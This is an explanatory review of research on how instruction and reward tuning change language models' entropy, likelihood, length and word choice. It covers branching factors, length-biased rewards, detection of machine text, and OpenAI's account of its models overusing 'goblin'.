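Yang and Holtzman used a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, to measure how concentrated a model's choices are. Like perplexity, it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. For each prompt, they generated 50 replies at a temperature of 1, using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9.

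The branching factor was about 12 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and about 1.2 for the tuned version, which correspond to entropies of 2.5 and 0.18 nats per token. In most cases, the branching factor also fell as the reply went on, for both base and tuned models. This fall within a reply is separate from the entropy collapse that happens during training.

The tenfold gap doesn't hold at every setting. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the tuned one. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on fewer tokens in both models, which limits how much they can differ.

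The decline in the base models seems to conflict with Braverman's and Cao's finding that base models become less predictable, but the sampling rules differed. Cao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, while Yang and Holtzman cut off the least likely 10% of the distribution at every step, which removes most of the tokens that could derail a text. The prompts also differed, so truncation may not fully explain the contrast.

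A low branching factor, like low entropy in general, doesn't show that a tuned model's text is likely under the base model, because that likelihood also depends on how far the two models diverge and where in the reply they diverge.

Yang and Holtzman suspect that tuning mainly steers the model toward openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would also have written predictable text. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write replies, with a much smaller tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplying one word whenever the base model gave no next token a high probability. Most of the supplied words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor then fell faster than it did without them.

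This shows that a few words can move a base model into more predictable text. It is weaker evidence that the base and tuned models differ mainly at the start of a reply. The tuned model supplied words where the base model was uncertain, not where the two disagreed, and base models in these experiments were usually less certain early in a reply anyway. Measuring the KL divergence between the two models at each position would test the claim directly.

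If the suggestion is right, a tuned reply could begin with an unlikely token and still have a high average likelihood. Suppose a base model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time. Its surprisal then averages 0.5 nats per token after "Sure" and 2 nats after any other opening. A tuned model always opens with "Sure" and then writes exactly what the base model would have written. Under the base model, the tuned reply has an average surprisal of 4.61 nats after one token, 0.91 after ten and 0.51 after 300. By the third token, the average is below the 2 nats of an ordinary base-model reply. The tuned model's divergence from the base model is 4.61 nats over the whole reply, all from the first token.

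### Longer replies with more entropy per token

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked whether a model's longer replies are more or less predictable per token than its shorter ones. They compared base and tuned versions of three models on four tasks. For each of 100 prompts per task, they sampled 100 replies of up to 4,000 tokens and calculated the correlation between reply length and average entropy per token. The table gives the correlations, averaged over prompts, for the base model and then the tuned one.

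| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.27, 0.38 | −0.02, 0.09 | −0.13, 0.23 |
| Programming | −0.38, 0.26 | −0.41, 0.61 | −0.27, 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | −0.26, −0.29 | 0.06, 0.52 | −0.23, 0.15 |
| Stories | −0.24, −0.13 | −0.27, 0.16 | −0.17, −0.02 |

Tuning raised the correlation between reply length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In nine of them, the tuned model's longer replies had more entropy per token than its shorter ones, while the base models mostly showed the opposite. Overall, the tuned models still had less entropy per token than the base models. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, for example, the branching factor fell from 5.31 to 1.51.

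These results are compatible with a branching factor that falls along each reply, because the correlation compares different replies as wholes. Suppose the entropy of a 100-token reply falls steadily from 0.3 to 0.1 nats per token, while that of a 400-token reply to the same prompt falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2. Both replies become more predictable as they go on, but the longer one has the higher average entropy, 0.35 nats per token against 0.20.

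Plots by position can hide this. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the running average of entropy at each position, using only the replies that had not yet ended. In the example, that curve would jump from 0.33 to 0.46 after the 100th token, although neither reply became less predictable there. Some of the steadiness they report for tuned models could come from short, predictable replies dropping out of the average.

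Cheng and colleagues interpret the positive correlation as a sign that longer replies stay informative instead of becoming redundant. In support, they found that differences in entropy per token predicted differences in meaning between replies nearly three times as strongly after tuning as before. But entropy measures how many options a model has, not how much a reader learns. A model might also write more when it is unsure how to solve a problem, which would produce the same correlation. In base models, some of the negative correlation could come from replies stuck in loops, which tend to be long and predictable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

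Tuning lowered Gemma's average entropy on stories from about 2.08 to 0.80 nats per token, but raised its total entropy per story from 692 to 892 nats. These figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. Measured under the model that wrote it, a typical story from the tuned model is therefore less likely as a whole than one from the base model, even though its tokens are much more likely on average.

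### Rewards that favour long replies

RLHF often makes replies longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward comes from length alone. They trained Llama 7B models on three tasks: open-ended questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations with an assistant (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped replies of similar length and compared the rewards before and after RLHF within each group.

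They also ran RLHF with a reward that ignored everything except length,

1 − |length/*L* − 1|,

where *L* is a target number of tokens. Language models acting as judges then compared each trained model's replies with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after ordinary RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
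| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer replies. The judges may also prefer long replies, so the win rates don't show that the models rewarded only for length were as good. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models, which learned to favour length even from preference data only slightly skewed toward longer replies. Changes to the training procedure often limited the growth in length but didn't eliminate it.

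A reward that depends only on length can greatly lower total log-likelihood without making any token unusual. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all replies of a given length by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose a reference model writes 100 tokens half the time and 230 tokens the other half, averaging 1.5 nats per token either way. A tuned model that always writes 230 tokens has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the reference, but the average total surprisal of its replies under the reference model rises from 247.5 to 345 nats, while surprisal per token stays at 1.5 nats.

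Total log-likelihood can fall even when tuning makes each token more likely. If the 230-token replies averaged only 1.2 nats per token, their total surprisal would still be 276 nats. Length could similarly confound the trade-off that Tan and colleagues reported.

Training with a length-only reward changes more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model wrote 118 tokens on average and beat the starting model 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won 48% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the length-only model wrote 167 tokens and won 53% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to add description instead.

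Dividing by length removes most of this bias, but not all. Surprisal often changes with position in a text, so a longer text can have a different average even if its writer chooses words the same way throughout. Comparing texts position by position, up to a length that all of them reach, avoids the problem.

### The missing comparison

Cao and colleagues plot base models' own samples beside human text. Yang and Holtzman, like Cheng and colleagues, follow tuned models along their replies, but they measure each model's own entropy. None of these studies plots the log-likelihood of reward-tuned text under its own base model at each position and compares it with human text.

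Mudireddy and colleagues scored an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, a reasoning model, under Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the running averages against length. Both texts' surprisal was several standard deviations above Llama's entropy at the same positions, so both were less predictable than tokens sampled from Llama would have been. But they scored only one text of each kind, and o1 Pro isn't a tuned version of Llama, so the test can't separate the effect of reward training from other differences between the two models.

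For open models, the missing measurement would require little more than scoring existing replies with the base model. If tuning mainly changes the opening, the tuned text should have high surprisal for the first few tokens, then surprisal no higher than that of the base model's own text. If odd wording appears throughout, surprisal should stay high at every position, and the total excess over the base model's text should keep growing with length.

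## Reward-tuned text compared with human writing

Text can come from people, imitation-trained models or reward-tuned models, and either a base model or a tuned one can score its likelihood, which gives six combinations. Separate studies cover most of these, but no single study seems to cover all six with the same prompts and the same pair of models.

### Tuned models as predictors of human text

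Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured how accurately tuned models still predict text they didn't write. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions, including Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, news published after the models were built, and conversations with assistants. The result for conversations is the most surprising, because tuning prepares a model for that kind of text.

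They then trained every model further on text from each collection. The tuned models still did worse than the base models, so a little retraining doesn't easily undo the loss.

A tuned model might score badly only because it is overconfident. If it ranks the possible next words correctly but puts 99% of its probability on the top one, its loss is large whenever a person chose the second. Li and colleagues therefore tested the ranking alone, by counting how many guesses a model needed to find the last word of a story passage. Tuning made the ranking worse too. The average rose from 7.6 guesses to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

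The tuned models predicted their own text better than the base models predicted theirs. They gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. But the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did on human text, so their confidence seems to be specific to their own writing.

Li and colleagues also generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They sampled the base models more narrowly (nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.7 instead of 0.9) so that both kinds of model had similar variety in their short word sequences. The tuned models still reused long passages much more than the base models did. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a tuned model's replies to the same prompt. Replies to a question about Python and JavaScript shared several long spans, word for word and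 in the same order, with varied text in between.

Li and colleagues think these "anchor spans" act as an outline that keeps a long reply coherent, and that any model trained to act will predict arbitrary text less well. There is good evidence that the spans recur across replies. The outline explanation is more speculative, because the repetition could also be a by-product of training narrowing the range of replies.

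These models date from 2023 and early 2024. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) repeats the variety test on Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, with ten replies to each of 200 questions. When replies with similar wording were grouped together, the base model's ten replies formed 9.3 groups on average and the tuned model's formed 3.6. All ten replies fell into a single group for 28.5% of the questions with the tuned model and 1% with the base model.

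### The same stories under different scoring models

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, ran a newer comparison with 28 models. Each model read a published story up to a given sentence, wrote a continuation with as many tokens as the author's next sentence, and scored both. Sui sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation. The table shows the surprisal of the author's sentence divided by that of the model's continuation, for stories from *The New Yorker*.

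| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

Tuning widened the gap in most model families but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small, so the effect probably depends on the training recipe. The effect was also smaller in larger models of the same family.

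The base models' ratios of about 2 in Sui's study are hard to explain, because Cao and colleagues found that base models' own samples became less predictable than human text. Sui's continuations are only a sentence long, so errors have little time to accumulate, but that should bring the ratio close to 1. Literary fiction may be unusually hard for these models, and Sui reports medians, which are little affected by the occasional sample that goes badly wrong. The change from base to tuned models is therefore better evidence than the size of either ratio.

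Sui then used a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to score the human-written *New Yorker* sentences and those of four other tuned models. Median surprisal was 3.11 nats per token for the *New Yorker* sentences, 3.06 for OLMo 3 7B, 2.85 for Qwen3 4B, and 2.74 for two sizes of Gemma 3. The *New Yorker* sentences had only 1.02 times the surprisal of OLMo's when Llama scored both, compared with 3.3 times when OLMo scored both.

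When one model scores text written by another, the score also includes the KL divergence between the two models. When Llama scored OLMo's text, this divergence added back nearly all of the difference from human text.

Another of Sui's measures depended less on the scoring model. It is a sentence's log-likelihood given the story so far, minus its log-likelihood with no context. With Llama as the scoring model, the story so far raised the log-likelihood of human authors' sentences by 1.31 nats per token and of the models' sentences by 1.73 to 1.93. The models' sentences therefore follow more predictably from what came before, even where their overall surprisal is close to that of human writing.

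### The six combinations

*Voice Under Revision* used a base model, the smallest GPT-2, to score personal stories and rewrites of them by tuned models from 2026. The original stories had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table converts these figures to nats per token and lists them with the other combinations.

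| Writer | Scored by a base model | Scored by a tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rita and colleagues: 1.95 for Wikipedia passages, under Llama 2 7B | Sui: 3.11 for *New Yorker* stories, under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Imitation-trained model | Rita and colleagues: 2.28 for continuations of the same passages, under the same model | No good data |
| Reward-tuned model | *Voice Under Revision*: 2.87 to 3.08 for rewrites, against 3.13 for the human originals, under GPT-2 | Sui: 2.74 to 3.06 for other models' text, on the same stories and under the same model as the human text |

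Figures are comparable only within a study, because different studies use different texts and scoring models. The best evidence on how tuned models score their own text comes from Li and colleagues, who measured a top-token probability of nearly 0.9.

The empty cell would show the likelihood a tuned model assigns to its base model's text. Li and colleagues didn't measure this and have only indirect evidence about it. When they tried to predict upcoming tokens from the models' internal states, a base model's states predicted tuned text better than a tuned model's states predicted base text. This suggests that the tuned model would assign quite a low likelihood to base text.

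The figures for tuned text under a base model are also weak evidence, because GPT-2 is not the base version of any of the three rewriting models and a rewrite probably keeps much of the person's wording. Karan and Du used the matching base model and found that reward-tuned replies to mathematics problems were more likely under it than its own replies.

A tuned model doesn't always write what its base model rates as likely. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers told tuned models to avoid something simple, such as commas or the word "the", and the quality of the replies collapsed. In at least one case, the poor reply had higher surprisal per token under the base model than a fuller reply that obeyed the same rule. But the test had only 20 pairs per model, and if the poor replies were shorter, that alone could have raised their surprisal per token.

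### How a phrase can be improbable and predictable at once

Suppose a tuned model almost always calls a city a "vibrant tapestry". It gives "vibrant" a probability of 0.9 at the start of the description, and "tapestry" a probability of 0.9 after "vibrant". Its base model, which has learned how people describe cities, gives the same two words probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. The phrase therefore has a surprisal of 0.2 nats under the tuned model and 11.5 nats under the base model.

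In a single 300-token reply, the phrase adds less than 0.04 nats per token to the average surprisal under the base model. But the tuned model writes the phrase about 81 times in 100 replies about cities, while the base model would write it about once in 100,000. Counting words across many texts can therefore reveal a habit that barely changes the average likelihood of one text.

The same example helps explain why tuned models predict human writing badly. The tuned model has only 19% of its probability left for all other descriptions of a city. If it divides this in the original proportions, each of them becomes about five times less likely, or 1.7 nats more surprising. People use those other descriptions nearly all the time, so the model's loss on human text rises by almost 1.7 nats at this point.

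### Likelihood-based detectors

The simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity, but an essay on an obscure subject can have high perplexity even if a machine wrote it. Methods such as DetectGPT and Binoculars try to correct for this.

DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares their log-likelihood with that of the original. Suppose a text has a log-likelihood of −600 and its copies average −640. The original is then near a local peak in log-likelihood, as sampled text tends to be, because most changes replace a probable word with a less probable one. If another text scores −650 and its copies average −655, the changes made little difference, which is more typical of human writing because people don't choose words by their probability under the model.

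Binoculars divides a text's average surprisal by the average surprisal that one model assigns to a second, related model's predictions at the same positions. If the text averages 3.0 nats and the predictions average 3.6, the ratio is 0.83 and the text looks machine-written. If the text also averaged 3.6 nats, the ratio would be 1, which is more typical of human writing.

Both methods rely on the writing model resembling the scoring model. When Sui used a separate scoring model, OLMo's large gap in surprisal almost disappeared, which shows how much this resemblance matters. A verbal habit can also make machine text look more human if the scoring model assigns it a low probability.

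*Voice Under Revision* found that rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, by 1.18 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for Claude Sonnet and 0.19 for Gemini. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, choosing the lower-perplexity text in a random pair would identify the rewrite about 80% of the time for GPT-5.4, 62% for Claude and 55% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither study ran DetectGPT or Binoculars, whose corrections to plain perplexity might improve detection.

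Sui also warns that a higher temperature, a different sampling rule or light paraphrasing could close the gap, and that detectors based on the gap would work best on fiction. The point about fiction holds only for the measure that depends on context. The ratio of human to model surprisal was about the same for fiction (3.11), student essays (3.07) and news (3.31).

Predictable human writing causes the opposite error, because a simple perplexity test classifies it as machine-generated. The test would misclassify the *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt that Mudireddy and colleagues scored.

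### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, studied which features distinguish model text from human writing. They took 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, gave each model about 500 words from each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the person had written next, on 66 features of grammar and style.

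GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often. The tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused both, while the base versions were much closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Vocabulary showed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models' most overused words were mostly accidents. Llama 3 8B, for example, used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated it 308 times.

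A classifier given only the 66 features could tell human text from any one model's, typically with 93 to 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier was about as accurate on tuned models but only about 75% accurate on base models. Accuracy dropped sharply on a different kind of text, scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5, so feature-based detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar models and genres.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the style of human English. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that newer models still overuse participial clauses and nominalisations, except for Qwen models writing stories. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays by people, essays written with models had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns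 and 33% more adjectives.

Tuned text also varies less than human text. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) prompted tuned models, mainly Llama 2 70B, to write their own versions of three collections of human text. The models saw the start of each Wikipedia or news article, or just the title of a question from the forum "Explain Like I'm 5". The researchers measured readability and four features of sentence structure in each collection, and Llama's text had a narrower spread than the human text in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

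On average, Llama's Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, and its forum answers were easier to read than those people wrote. In most cases, the model produced fewer of the unusually complex texts and sentences found in human writing. A model's average can therefore be close to the human average even if its texts leave out much of the human range of complexity.

Ju and colleagues didn't test base models, so tuning may not be the main cause of this narrowing. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that sentence lengths varied less in news articles from six models than in human-written ones. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes those six as base models, which suggests that some narrowing happens before reward training. It also notes that researchers have hardly studied how instruction tuning and RLHF affect the variety of a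 model's grammar.

Tuning can remove a stylistic feature as well as add one. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, and the tuned version used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are too few to prove much, but the base model also used list and heading markup 28 times, compared with 5 for the tuned model.

### Whether human feedback causes overused words

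Comparing base and tuned models can't show whether these habits come from supervised fine-tuning or from reward optimisation, because the tuned models usually went through both. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to test the role of human feedback directly.

They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced the originals. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned one. "Nuanced" rose more steeply, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the base model used it only about once in 2.3 million words. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it also used all but one of them more often than people did.

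Juzek and Ward then checked whether human raters like the overused words. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the version with more of the overused words.

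Even such a small preference could have a large effect on a language model. The usual model of human choices sets the log-odds of choosing one text over another equal to the difference in their rewards, which here would be 0.096. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then implies that training at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 6.8, and training at β = 0.02 by 122.

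The preference itself is uncertain, though. Juzek and Ward's main test was significant (p < 0.01), but it treats the ratings as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair had over 100 ratings. Their regression allows for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0%, not from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

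When the wordier version in a pair included "nuanced", raters also favoured the less wordy version, with only 46.6% choosing the one with "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous, as "delve" seems to have done. In their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), raters seemed to treat "delve" differently from other overused words.

The experiment makes human feedback a plausible cause but doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning isn't known to produce overused words. But many of the answers used for fine-tuning come from other tuned models, and a model that imitates them could pick up their vocabulary without being trained on a reward itself.

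### Goblins in ChatGPT

A developer can look for the cause more directly because it has the rewards and training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

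The habit was concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response as with other settings. The chatbot was instructed to use playful language in this personality, which could explain some of the difference.

OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is stronger evidence about reward than a comparison of base and tuned models, because it holds the task fixed and identifies a particular reward.

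OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them, so the reward had changed the model's general style.

Supervised fine-tuning could then spread the habit. OpenAI reuses some model outputs as fine-tuning examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits. A model trained on such examples learns by imitation to write a word that an earlier model learned from a reward, so the effects of imitation and reward can be hard to separate even with full access to the training data.

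OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.
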